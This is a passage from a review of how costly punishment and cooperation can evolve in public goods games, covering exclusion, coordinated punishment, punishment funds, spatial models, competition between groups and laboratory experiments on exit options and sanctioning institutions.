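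The choice of strategies may also matter. Podder and colleagues allowed 88 strategies but left out those they considered counterintuitive, such as contributing only in groups with a bad record. They did this partly to limit the effects of random drift, but drift between strategies with equal payoffs is what undermines cooperation in many of these models.

### Which strategies a model allows

García and Traulsen propose that modellers should include every strategy of the same complexity and use the dynamics to determine which ones matter. Two of the original four strategies contribute, so the 2007 population would contribute half the time even if payoffs had no influence. With the full set of 24 strategies, it would contribute a third of the time. Part of the difference between the two models therefore comes from the choice of strategies rather than from payoffs.

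A strategy can also affect the outcome without ever being common, as non-participation does in the 2007 model. A modeller who included only behavior that people often display might leave out the strategy the result depends on.

Including every possible strategy isn't always right either. It makes little sense to let people punish others for actions they can't observe. García and Traulsen want models to state explicitly how people interact, which also limits the strategies that belong in a model. On this view, the disagreement over 4, 9 or 24 strategies is about what people can see and whom they can reach.

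### Which strategies people are likely to try

Even with a fixed list of strategies, the result depends on how often players try each one, as it did when punishers appeared less often than the other types. When exploration is rare, a strategy that succeeds half as often as another but appears twice as often does equally well. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* shows that when two strategies compete, a large enough difference in how often they appear can outweigh any payoff disadvantage, unless selection is infinitely strong.

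The paper applies this to people who are reluctant to give up the safety of staying out. Let q be the rate at which non-participants try something else, relative to the rate for everyone else. The balance equations for the four original strategies then give shares in these proportions:

- cooperators 1
- defectors 1
- non-participants 1/q
- punishers M/2 + 1

In a population of M = 100, punishers dominate 94 per cent of the time when q = 1 and 81 per cent when q = 0.1. When q = 0.01, they dominate only 33 per cent of the time, and non-participants 65 per cent. Non-participation becomes more common than punishment once q falls below about 0.02, or below about 0.09 in a population of 20. A modest reluctance to join in therefore has little effect, but people who almost never give up the safety of non-participation can keep punishers out most of the time.

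This caution lengthens the wait between punishers' attempts to enter the population. Each attempt is no less likely to succeed, and punishers who get in last as long as before. The effect is larger in small populations, where drift ends punishers' dominance sooner and the wait therefore takes up more of the total time.

*The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* also examines what happens if players can change only one part of their strategy at a time. A player can then switch from any of the 24 strategies to only five others, by choosing one of the two other actions or reversing one of her three rules about punishment. Under the usual assumption, she could switch to any of the other 23.

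A non-participant who punishes nobody can't become a contributor who punishes defectors in one step, because that would require changing both her action and a rule. If the same restriction applied to the original four strategies, punishers could arise only among cooperators, where they have a 1 in 100 chance of taking over. The balance equations then give punishers, cooperators and defectors 20 per cent each and non-participants 40 per cent. These are the same shares as when punishers also fine people for staying out, because in both cases punishers lose their direct route from non-participation.

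With all 24 strategies available, non-participants can become contributors who punish defectors by another route. They can first adopt the rule of punishing defectors, which doesn't lower their payoff while there are none, and start contributing later. Contributors who punish defectors therefore remain among the three most common types in the paper's calculations, along with non-participants who punish contributors and non-participants who punish nobody. When players could switch to any strategy, the top three included defectors who punish non-participants instead of non-participants who punish nobody, so changing one thing at a time favours the latter.

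## Routes that need no exit option

Nobody can opt out of an invasion or a changing climate. When everyone has to take part, there are no non-participants to displace the defectors, so a rare punisher has to succeed against the defectors themselves. In the running example (n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, with fines of 1 that cost 0.3 each), her payoff is −1.6 per game. Reward funds can start cooperation without an exit option, but they need an outsider's money. In the other proposals, the punisher keeps the defectors' share of the public good, gets them to contribute later, splits the cost of punishing with others, or lives among people like herself.

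### Exclusion that pays for itself

In *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, Sasaki and Uchida replaced the fine with exclusion. An excluder contributes c and then pays γ for each defector she keeps from sharing the pot. The remaining members divide the whole pot.

A lone excluder in a group of defectors removes them all and keeps everything her own contribution produced. She earns

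(r − 1)c − γ(n − 1).

Nearly all defectors are in other groups and earn 0, so her strategy spreads if

γ < (r − 1)c/(n − 1),

which is 0.5 in the running example. If an exclusion costs 0.3, the same as a fine, she earns 0.8. The difference from the peer punisher's −1.6 is 2.4, which is exactly what the four defectors take from the pot when she only fines them.

With M = 100 and s = 0.1 under the comparison rule, a lone excluder takes over a population of defectors with probability of about 0.087, compared with 0.0025 for a lone peer punisher. If exclusion costs more than 0.5, excluders, like punishers, must reach a threshold share of the population before they do better than defectors. At a cost of 1, that share is half.

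Most of the gain comes from removing the last defector:

| Defectors removed | Excluder's share of the pot | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.55 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 1.50 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.80 |

When Sasaki and Uchida let each excluder remove only one defector, excluders could no longer spread when rare. Excluders also have more trouble in large groups, where there are more people to remove. If each exclusion costs 0.3, a lone excluder succeeds only in groups of seven or fewer. In a group of five, she succeeds only if at least 85 per cent of her attempts to exclude work.

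This result shares a weakness with Fowler's model, in which a lone contributor could profit from a joint effort. Once the excluder has removed everyone else, she alone pays for and uses the good, yet she still triples her money. Under the others-only rule, she would get nothing back and end with −2.2, the same as a lone punisher. The model therefore suits goods that one person can produce and fence off, such as a vegetable plot, better than joint efforts such as a whale hunt.

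Excluders also cope better than punishers with cooperators who leave the work to others. Take a group of three cooperators, one defector and one more player. If the fifth player is an excluder, she earns 1.7 and the three cooperators earn 2 each. If she is a cooperator, nobody removes the defector and she earns 1.4. While excluders are rare, most cooperators are in groups without one. At a cost of 0.3, excluders therefore earn more than cooperators on average whenever defectors are present, until excluders reach about 21 per cent of the population. A share of about 4.5 per cent is enough to keep defectors from spreading. Occasional defectors thus bring the excluders' share back up when it falls, whereas under peer punishment every defector who appears lowers the punishers' share slightly.

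When there are no defectors, cooperators can still replace excluders by drift. But if exploration is very rare and players always copy a better earner, the balance equations used for the optional game show that the population consists of excluders 98 per cent of the time for M = 100, even without an exit option. Once defectors have taken over, the next excluder to appear displaces them directly.

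Sasaki and Uchida assume that spotting defectors costs little or nothing. If excluders paid for monitoring in every game, cooperators would earn more than excluders even when nobody defects, and full cooperation would no longer be stable. But a small monitoring cost wouldn't stop a lone excluder from spreading among defectors, since she has a payoff margin of 0.8.

*Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) finds that when groups meet repeatedly, the round in which excluders act is also crucial, because it determines how much defectors can gain beforehand. Excluders can also contribute to a common fund instead of acting individually, but *Indirect exclusion can promote cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) reports earlier work finding that individual exclusion does better when excluding someone lowers the excluder's payoff only slightly.

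### Keeping defectors out from the start

A group can also refuse to admit defectors. Nakamaru and Yokoyama compared open and closed membership. They began every simulation with a population of defectors only, so cooperators had to spread from rarity.

Each player in their model has a record that starts at zero, rises by one with every contribution and falls by one with every defection. Each player also has a standard that they expect others to meet. In each of ten rounds, about five candidates gather, and those who are admitted play. The multiplier on contributions is between 1 and 2, too low to sustain the cycle in the optional game.

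Cooperation spread when a candidate needed the members' unanimous consent, and also when she had to meet their average standard. It did not spread when a single lenient member could let her in. Open membership failed because defectors were willing to join any group that had good contributors.

When defectors are common, strict groups reject so many players that hardly anyone earns anything. Contributors who get into a group together can then earn more than the rest. Rejection empties the groups much as voluntary exit does, but it doesn't require defectors to choose to leave.

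These simulations show growth from rarity, but they generously assume that members give up no payoff to reject a candidate and that everybody knows everybody's record. Small communities may come close to meeting these assumptions. On Sado Island in Japan, Nakamaru and a coworker interviewed a woman in a savings club with seven or eight other elderly women. Anyone who wanted to join needed the consent of every member.

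### Defectors who respond to fines

In the models so far, defectors keep defecting after they are fined. In Gilbert Roberts's *When Punishment Pays*, however, groups play many rounds together, and defectors contribute for as long as the fines they have paid exceed the net cost of their past contributions. According to the review *Punishment*, biologists' classic definition of punishment requires this kind of response, in which the target behaves more cooperatively towards the punisher afterwards.

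The net cost of contributing, c(1 − r/n), is 0.4 in the running example, so a fine of 1 brings about 2.5 extra contributions. The punisher receives 0.6 from each, so she gets back 1.5 for a fine that cost her 0.3. In general, fining a defector pays if

γ < βr/(n − r).

Suppose a lone punisher who always contributes joins four of these defectors. She ends the first round with −1.6, as usual. By then each defector has paid a fine of 1, so all four contribute for the next three rounds, and she earns 2 in each of them. Her total is positive after two rounds and reaches 4.4 after four, when her co-players have 5.6 each. They earn more than she does because they spend nothing on punishing others, but they are a tiny fraction of all defectors, and the rest have earned nothing.

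Roberts simulated ten linked populations of 3,000 players, who played in groups of three with r = 2. A fine of 3 cost the punisher 1. Contributing and punishing were separate traits, so players could also punish without contributing. Every run began with a population of defectors who never punished:

| Version of the simulation | Players with a contributing strategy | Players who punish |
|---|---|---|
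| No fines | 0.9% | – |
| Defectors ignore fines | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Defectors respond, 1 round | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| Defectors respond, 4 rounds | 93.5% | 32.3% |
| Defectors respond, 20 rounds | 93.9% | 50.9% |

Punishers spread however rare they are at first, as long as they meet the same people again and fines change those people's behavior. They stop spreading at about half the population because one punisher in a group is often enough, and the others then do better by leaving the punishing to her.

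The benefit shrinks as groups grow, because the punisher receives a smaller share of each extra contribution. With Roberts's parameter values, the multiplier must exceed 0.75 in groups of three, 2 in groups of eight and 5 in groups of twenty.

With a multiplier of 0.75, contributions lose a quarter of their value. A punisher can still gain from fining because she gets a share of what others contribute, whether or not the group as a whole gains. In one simulation with r = 1, where the group only gets back what it puts in, 96 per cent of players ended up with a contributing strategy. Punishers can therefore spread contributions that don't benefit the group even when punishers start out rare, as well as preserve such contributions when they are already common.

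The main weakness is that Roberts assumed defectors respond to fines by contributing, instead of letting that response evolve. Once punishers are around, defectors do better to respond, since contributing reduces their payoff less than the fine would. But before the first punisher appears, defectors who would ignore fines earn as much as those who would respond, so the tendency to respond could disappear by drift. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) also argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that modest punishment can recruit much cooperation.

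### Punishing only in company

In a large group, a lone punisher may never recover the cost of fining everyone. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles therefore modeled punishers who act only if enough others will join them. Groups of 18 stay together for 25 periods on average. The first period has three steps:

1. Each punisher pays to signal that she is willing to punish.
2. If at least a threshold number of other players signal, the punishers contribute. Otherwise they defect and punish nobody.
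3. If they contributed, they jointly punish everyone who didn't.

Players who don't punish start by defecting but, like Roberts's responsive defectors, contribute after being punished. Nobody needs to signal again in later periods, because everyone has seen whether the group punishes.

With c = 1, signalling costs 1.5, and a defector loses 1.5 in total however many people punish her. If p players punish, each pays 1.5/p² per defector, so a lone punisher pays 1.5, two pay about 0.38 each, and four pay about 0.09 each. The total cost of punishing a defector halves each time the number of punishers doubles. This reflects the assumption that a badly outnumbered target can't do much harm in return.

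Suppose the multiplier is 4 and a group contains 14 defectors and four punishers, each of whom punishes only if at least three others will too. In the first period, each punisher loses 1.5 by signaling, 1.3 by punishing the defectors, and a net 0.1 by contributing. After that, if nobody makes a mistake, everyone contributes and earns 3 per period, so the punishers make up their losses in the second period.

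A lone punisher who acted without waiting for other punishers would lose 25.5 by punishing the other 17 members in the first period. Players in the model also fail to contribute 10 per cent of the time. Punishing these lapses would take about 2.6 from her payoff in each later period, almost as much as the 2.7 she would gain from everyone's contributions, so she would never recover her initial loss.

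### Why some relatedness is needed

Waiting for others limits the loss but doesn't make signalling profitable. If groups form at random, a rare punisher nearly always finds that nobody else has signalled, so she loses 1.5 for nothing and does worse than the defectors. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles found that punishers couldn't invade under these conditions at any threshold above zero, although they could persist once common.

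The outcome can change if group members are slightly related, because punishers then meet each other more often than by chance. The model uses a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. Even when punishers are extremely rare in the population, each one then has on average about 1.2 others among her 17 co-members. With a multiplier of 4, punishers invade if they require one, two or three others. At higher thresholds they must already be fairly common to spread, because groups with enough of them are otherwise too rare.

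With a multiplier of 2, punishers can't invade at any threshold, so a little relatedness isn't enough by itself. The total cost of punishing must also fall as more people take part. If it stayed the same, punishers would have to be much more common before punishment became stable.

### Why free-riders don't undo it

A punisher has an advantage only in groups that have exactly as many punishers as they need. If she stopped punishing in such a group, the other punishers would stop too, and she would lose the benefits of everyone's contributions. In groups with more punishers than necessary, she would do better by leaving the punishing to the others. The population settles at a mixture in which these gains and losses balance.

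Boyd, Gintis and Bowles tested this mixture by adding second-order free-riders, who contribute from the first period if enough players have signalled but never punish. They avoid the initial fine, so they replace the players who start by defecting. The punishers' share stays about the same because their presence still decides whether many groups cooperate at all.

They also considered "liars", who signal but don't punish. Liars could trigger punishment by others without sharing the losses from punishing, so signalling has to lower their payoff by more than they would gain in the first period. The value of 1.5 meets this condition.

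The model predicts that only some people will punish, because punishers with high thresholds can't invade a population with low thresholds. Even so, when each punisher requires three others, groups still achieve about two thirds of the gains possible with higher thresholds.

Roberts objects that if people can agree to punish, they could agree to cooperate instead, which would make punishment redundant. But in the model, four willing people out of 18 can make the other 14 contribute without their agreement, and those 14 would have no reason to keep a mere promise to cooperate. The assumption that people prefer to punish with others also has some support. Molleman, Koelle and colleagues (2019) found that the most common preference was to punish somebody only if another person did too.

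### When defectors organise as well

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles let punishers coordinate against defectors, but didn't let defectors coordinate against punishers. McCabe (2014) removed this restriction in *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*. Players who coordinated to punish defectors could still invade a population of defectors who never punish, but not one of defectors who coordinate to punish contributors.

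Under the cost rule, 14 such defectors in a group of 18 could impose a loss of 1.5 on each of the four contributors, and each defector would bear a cost of less than 0.01 per target. The newcomers could punish in the same way, but at a much higher cost per punisher than the majority.

It is less clear that these defectors would become common. If they also had to pay 1.5 to signal, they would pay it even when there was no contributor to punish, so ordinary defectors would earn more and replace them. Coordinated punishers of defectors could then spread again. By contrast, antisocial punishment in Rand and Nowak's optional game costs nothing until a contributor appears.

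García and Traulsen (2019) examined the same problem for punishment funds in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*. Players could support a fund that fines defectors, one that fines contributors, both or neither. Funds against contributors reduced cooperation when players couldn't see which funds existed. But if players could see the funds before deciding whether to contribute, cooperation became common even without an exit option.

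In that case the population settles at a mixture of supporters of the fund against defectors and "opportunists", who contribute only when that fund exists. With n = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and a fee of 0.7, a supporter always earns 1.3, because her own support is enough to establish the fund and everybody then contributes. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of her four co-players supports the fund and 0 otherwise. If a share x of the population are opportunists, the two earn the same when

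2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3,

so x is about 77 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent are supporters, and they are enough to establish the fund in 73 per cent of groups.

A lone supporter can spread among opportunists, who earn nothing until she arrives. She can't spread among unconditional defectors, who would ignore her fund and leave her with −1.7. But the two types behave alike as long as no fund exists, so a population can drift from one to the other. If it starts with unconditional defectors, a supporter can spread only after it drifts to opportunists. A supporter of a fund against contributors would do worse than either type, because the existing fund would fine her.

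Frequent experimenting is another route, since punishers prevailed in the compulsory game when players often tried new strategies at random. Hauser, Nowak and Rand show in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* that this also depends on who can punish. With enough experimenting, all strategies become equally common. In that case, if the only strategies are cooperators, defectors and peer punishers, contributors earn about 0.73 more than defectors on average at the running example's values. But if every combination of contributing and punishing is available, contributors and defectors pay equal fines, and contributors earn 0.4 less than defectors, as they would without punishment.

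### Punishers among neighbours

Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, placed equal numbers of cooperators, defectors and peer punishers on a square grid. Each player took part in five overlapping groups of five and copied only its nearest neighbours. With r = 3.8, punishers took over the whole grid if fines were heavy enough and punishing didn't reduce their own payoffs too much.

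Defectors do well at first, because the random starting arrangement puts contributors next to them. Only small clusters of contributors survive. Inside a cluster there are no defectors to fine, so cooperators and punishers earn the same and drift into separate patches. Each type then faces the defectors on its own. Punishers push the defectors back, while cooperators lose ground and eventually disappear. Second-order free-riding stops being a problem because the free-riders no longer live next to the punishers who protect them.

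This explains how punishment spreads from surviving clusters, but not how a cluster forms, because a third of the players are punishers at the start. In one of the simulations, a fine from four punishers came to 0.3 per group, and fining four defectors cost 0.2. With those payoffs, a single punisher on a grid of defectors would earn −2.2, while each of her nearest neighbours would earn about 1.4. A heavy enough fine could save her here, unlike in a very large mixed population, because the players she fines are the same ones who might copy her. But the fine of 0.3 would have to rise to about 7.4, some 25 times as much.

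Helbing and colleagues also tried punishers who themselves defect. These punishers help cooperation only when fines are moderate, because they fine one another too. If the fine is too heavy, they die out, and the grid ends up as it would without punishment.

Later work has reduced the fines that clusters need. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025), some punishers double both their fines and their spending in groups where at least half the members contribute. They eliminated defectors with fines about 15 per cent lower than those needed by punishers who doubled both in mostly defecting groups. These simulations also began with many punishers. A lone punisher would be in groups with four defectors, so she would pay as much as an ordinary punisher.

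Antisocial punishment also weakens this route. Hauser and colleagues cite earlier work on two-player games on a grid, in which rare contributors could no longer invade a population of defectors once the defectors could punish them.

### Competition between groups

Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson proposed in 2003 that punishment could spread because groups with more contributors defeat or replace other groups. Such competition does not easily sustain plain cooperation, because a cooperator's disadvantage relative to a defector stays at 0.4 per game however rare defectors are. A punisher's disadvantage relative to a cooperator shrinks as defectors become rarer, and is only 0.012 when 1 per cent of players defect. Even weak competition between groups can offset a difference this small.

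Like those of Shin and colleagues, the 2003 simulations began with punishers filling one group and defectors filling all the others. They therefore show how punishment spreads between groups and persists, but not how the first group came to punish.

Chance could produce such a group if it were very small. Suppose five people play only with one another and copy only one another. A lone punisher then fines all her rivals in every game and ends up with a payoff 1.2 lower than theirs. Under the comparison rule with s = 1, her strategy has about a 12 per cent chance of taking over the group. The chance is about 0.6 per cent in a group of ten and less than one in ten million in a group of twenty. Competition between groups could thus spread punishment that begins by chance in a few tiny groups, but it does not explain well how punishment starts in groups of twenty or more.

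Bowles and Gintis (2003) report a more favorable result in *The evolution of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*. In simulations approximating conditions in the 100,000 years before people domesticated plants and animals, individuals who contributed and punished at a cost to themselves were highly likely to spread even when initially rare.

Competition between groups may be more useful for explaining which rules people enforce. Since punishment can stabilise harmful customs as well as helpful ones, *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* treats this competition as the process that selects rules that benefit the group. The competition doesn't require war or extinction, because people can also imitate a more successful group or move to it.

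### What each route requires

The table compares the conditions under which these models work. "Repetition" means the same players meet again and can react to what happened before.

| Route | Growth from rarity? | Information | Relatedness | Repetition | Excludable benefit | Spatial or group structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying to exclude | Yes, if exclusion is cheap and reliable | Who defected | No | No | Yes | No |
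| Selective admission | Yes, in simulations | Everyone's record | No | Yes, to build records | Yes | No |
| Responsive defectors | Yes, if a fine brings in more than it costs | Who defected | No | Yes | No | No |
| Coordinated punishment | Yes, with a multiplier of 4 and a low threshold | Who will punish | About 0.07 | Yes | No | No |
| Visible punishment fund | Yes, after drift to opportunists | Which funds exist | No | No | No | No |
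| Local interaction | No, only from clusters | Who defected | No | No | No | Fixed neighbours |
| Competition between groups | Usually only from a whole group of punishers | Who defected | No | No | No | Separate, competing groups |

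## What laboratory experiments show

Laboratory experiments can test short steps in the process, such as whether people leave when others defect and come back when others stay out. They can also test whether people choose to enter games with sanctions, and whether punishment grows when only a minority begins with it. They can't show how often a population would punish in the long run, because a session lasts a few dozen rounds, while a population of punishers in the 2007 model can last for thousands of periods. They also can't make punishers very rare, since one player in a group of 14 is already 7 per cent of it.

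### The cycle with real players

Semmann and colleagues tested the predicted cycle of cooperation, defection and non-participation with 280 biology students, who had no way to punish. The students played 57 anonymous rounds in 20 groups of 14. In each round, a computer picked six of the 14, who could stay out for €1.25 or join the game. Those who joined then decided whether to contribute €1.25, without knowing how many others had joined. Contributions were multiplied by 3.6 and shared equally among everyone who joined, so contributing paid for itself when two or three students joined but not when more did.

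For the first seven rounds, the students saw false results. Six groups saw mostly defectors, eight saw mostly cooperators and six saw mostly non-participants. In round eight, the most common choice was, as predicted, to stay out after seeing mostly defectors, to contribute after seeing mostly non-participants and to defect after seeing mostly cooperators. In the next 50 rounds they saw the true results, and the most common strategy changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite one.

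This is good evidence for the first part of the exit route, in which non-participants displace defectors and cooperators then return. The researchers controlled what the students saw at the start, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. It is less clear that the students copied whoever earned more, as players in the models do. They could instead have worked out which choice would pay best if the others carried on as before.

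Over the last 30 rounds, about 32 per cent stayed out, 30 per cent cooperated and 38 per cent defected. These averages are weak evidence by themselves, because students choosing at random would have split evenly among the three options. At the model's rest point, 42 per cent stay out, so more students took part than predicted.

Defectors earned €1.46 on average and cooperators €1.32. This €0.14 gap matches the payoff formula when a third of the players stay out. In the model, all three strategies earn the same average payoff over a cycle, but in the experiment defectors earned significantly more than the €1.25 paid for staying out.

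### How much the exit has to pay

In *Voluntary participation and cooperation in a collective-good game*, Boun My and Chalvignac (2010) found that an exit option could help cooperation recover, but only if it paid enough. They put 135 people into fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. Each player received ten tokens per round, and every token contributed paid 0.75 to each participant. Nine groups had to play, nine could leave for a payoff of 11, and nine could leave for 16. Each player earned 10 if everyone defected, so both exit payoffs met the models' condition that staying out must pay more than universal defection.

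Even so, players chose to leave in only 3.5 per cent of cases when leaving paid 11, and in 16 per cent when it paid 16. In a draft of the paper, Boun My and Chalvignac report that contributions averaged 43 per cent of the maximum in the compulsory game, 33 per cent with the lower exit payoff and 35 per cent with the higher one. The higher exit payoff counteracted the usual decline in contributions over time but didn't raise their average level.

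The experiment's rules left out the small-group advantage that brings cooperators back in the model. A contributor got back 0.75 per token in a group of any size, so contributing always reduced the contributor's own earnings. Small groups also produced less per person, and two players who contributed everything earned 15 each, less than the 16 they could get by leaving. Because the groups were fixed, a player could leave as a signal to free-riders, which would be pointless in models that draw new groups every time.

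### Exit combined with fines or rewards

In *The take-it-or-leave-it option*, Sasaki and colleagues predicted that an exit option would help a punishing authority more than a rewarding one. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (Bravo and Squazzoni, 2013) reports nearly the opposite result from an experiment with 144 students. The students played in groups of six that changed every round. A contributor gave up 10 units to provide 20 units to the other members, and got nothing back from her own contribution. An outside authority fined defectors 5 units, rewarded contributors with 5 units, or did neither.

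| Incentive | Contributed, compulsory game | Contributed if taking part, optional game | Stayed out, optional game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 21% | 1% |
| Fine | 55% | 45% | 15% |
| Reward | 32% | 49% | 2% |

Including non-participants, only about 38 per cent of all decisions in the optional game with fines were contributions. The option not to take part therefore seems to have weakened punishment, although the difference between 55 and 45 per cent is only weakly significant.

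The experiment doesn't refute the prediction, because the fine was too small. A defector saved 10 units and was fined only 5, so defecting was always profitable, whereas a lone defector in the model bears the authority's whole penalty. The exit option was also unattractive. Without fines, staying out earned players nothing, the same as if everyone defected, so it is unsurprising that hardly anyone left.

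The result for rewards is harder to explain with the models. Contributions rose from 32 to 49 per cent although almost nobody used the exit. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that people expected better behavior from others who had chosen to take part. But each condition had only one session of 24 students, who kept meeting one another, so chance differences between sessions could explain part of the increase.

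A more recent experiment, *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (2026), includes a treatment that combines exit with punishment by the players themselves. Three players share a project with a fourth person in a different role. Any of the three can stay out for 25 points, and then takes no part in that round's contributions or punishment. If two stay out, the project doesn't take place.

These rules are close to those García and Traulsen defended, under which non-participants can neither punish nor be punished. Players can also pay 3 points to see what the others did in the previous round. Another treatment offers the same information, so comparing the two treatments can isolate the effect of being able to leave. But the design has only three potential punishers, so it can't test how punishment spreads when it starts out rare.

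### Moving to a community with sanctions

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose between two games, rather than between playing and staying out. Their 84 participants formed seven groups of 12. In each of 30 rounds, everyone joined either a community with sanctions or one without, and played a public goods game with those who had made the same choice. Each person could contribute up to 20 units, and the multiplier was 1.6. Members of the sanctioning community could then spend one unit to take three from another member or to give them one.

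In the first round, only 37 per cent of participants chose the community with sanctions. They contributed about 13 units each, compared with 7 in the other community, but earned less because they punished so much. By the last round, 93 per cent were in the community with sanctions. Over the whole experiment, contributions averaged 18.3 units with sanctions and 2.9 without.

This choice differs from the exit option. Unlike a non-participant, a person who avoided sanctions in the experiment still faced free-riders, and once everyone in that community had stopped contributing, she earned the payoff of universal defection. Small communities also offered no special advantage, because with a multiplier of 1.6 a contributor loses money on her own contribution even in a pair.

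In the model, punishers enter when there is nobody to fine, but in the experiment, 16 per cent of the first members of the sanctioning community contributed 5 units or less, and others fined them heavily from the start. Contributors who punished made up 13 per cent of all participants but about 35 per cent of that community. Letting people choose a community thus brought the punishers together, much as clustering does on a grid.

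Higher earnings help explain why the others followed. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the sanctioning community earned more than free-riders outside it. But earnings don't explain why 63 per cent of the people who joined the community began to punish immediately, since those who contributed without punishing earned more. Gürerk and colleagues attribute this to conformity. The newcomers may also have already believed that free-riders deserve punishment, a belief the evolutionary models don't assume.

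Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The last two columns give the averages with and without sanctions in the final round:

| Laboratory | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Contributions, with / without | Earnings, with / without |
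|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 37% | 93% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 16.1 / 3.0 | 48.0 / 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 18.9 / 3.4 | 50.6 / 42.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 18.2 / 2.1 | 49.1 / 41.3 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 |

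Five laboratories met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings could have been due to chance, and in Oxford too few people chose sanctions.

The first column matters most for the emergence problem. In every new laboratory, more than half of participants chose sanctions at the outset, so sanctions grew from a minority only in the original experiment. The replication is strong evidence that communities with sanctions attract and keep members, but weaker evidence that they can start with few members.

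The sanctioning community allowed both punishments and rewards. When Gürerk and colleagues later offered them separately, the punishment community did as well as the combined one. Cooperation in the reward community started fairly high and then declined, and people kept moving back and forth between communities. This fits the theoretical result that rewards are better at starting cooperation than at sustaining it.

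### Sorting, norms and learning

Sanctions may depend on people who are already willing to cooperate. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, observed how people played a public goods game, then grouped cooperative people together and uncooperative people together. When the experimenters imposed heavy punishments, both kinds of group generally followed rules that demanded high contributions. But uncooperative groups did not reach high cooperation when they had to develop the institution themselves by voting.

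Sanctions can therefore change the behavior of people who wouldn't otherwise contribute, but such people may not introduce sanctions on their own. The sanctioning community's success probably depended on the minority who were ready to punish from the first round. The experiments don't show where this minority comes from, which researchers try to explain with evolutionary models.

Agreement about what people ought to do also seems to help. *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (2018) reports an experiment in which people could move between groups with different sanctions and reach a consensus on appropriate behavior. Effective peer sanctions emerged quickly, with little need for punishment. The models of exit leave out this consensus, although it could serve some of the same purpose as the signals in the theory of coordinated punishment.

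Learning also helps explain the slow start in the original experiment. When Gürerk and colleagues told new participants how earlier groups had fared, the newcomers were less reluctant to join the punishment community and reached full cooperation sooner. Some of the early reluctance therefore came from misjudging which community would pay better.

### Choosing between peer punishment and a fund

Sigmund and colleagues predicted that supporters of a punishment fund would dominate if the fund also fined people who didn't pay into it, and that peer punishers would dominate otherwise. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski tested this with 20 groups of five in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons* (2012). Players could contribute €0.50 to a pot with a multiplier of 3.1, or stay out and receive €0.40. A peer punisher paid €0.50 for each fine of €1. A fund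 supporter paid €0.50 in advance, and the fund then fined each offender €1 per supporter.

Six groups could use only peer punishment, six only the fund, and eight could use both. After some practice, the groups played 10 rounds without second-order punishment and then 15 with it.

As predicted, second-order punishment made no significant difference to peer punishment. It greatly increased support for the fund, which had previously been rare when the fund was the only option. When both options were available, a majority supported the fund in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared. In the groups with only the fund, average earnings fell by about a third. If everyone contributes and pays the fee, each player earns €0.55, compared with €1.05 if everyone contributes and nobody pays.

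One result went against the model's prediction that peer punishers dominate when there is no second-order punishment. In that case, players with both options used the fund slightly more than peer punishment. The low figure for peer punishment is hard to interpret, though, because most players contributed, and a decision to punish has no effect when there are no defectors.

All the groups played with second-order punishment last, so part of the change could reflect experience with the game. The experimenters also called the fund "police", which may have suggested that people ought to support it. But peer punishment didn't change significantly under the same order of play, so experience alone is unlikely to explain the change.

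Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, avoided the problem of order by giving the two versions of the fund to different groups. They assigned 238 students in Vienna to 18 groups of 12 to 14 for 50 rounds. In each round, players chose between a game without punishment, a game with peer punishment, a game with a fund, and staying out and receiving 0.5 units. The games used the others-only rule, with a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3. Peer punishers paid 0.5 for each fine of 1 they imposed, and paying into the fund also cost 0.5.

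| | Fund fines only defectors | Fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose peer punishment, first round | 56% | 55% |
| Chose the fund, first round | 31% | 36% |
| Chose peer punishment, last round | 48% | 33% |
| Chose the fund, last round | 19% | 63% |
| All decisions that were contributions | 49% | 88% |
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

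Zhang and colleagues counted a group as settled if a majority chose the same game in each of the last ten rounds. The other six groups, all with the weaker fund, did not settle.

The results strongly support the prediction that a fund needs to fine people who don't pay for it. Players who chose the fund's game paid the fee in 3,155 of 3,174 cases when the fund fined non-payers, but in only 54 of 1,149 cases when it didn't.

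When peer punishment competed with the stronger fund, it lasted better than the model predicts, even though only 9 per cent of decisions in the peer game were to punish. Players who punished ended with 3.8 units on average, compared with 4.8 for cooperators who did not. Still, only 16 per cent of decisions in that game were to free-ride.

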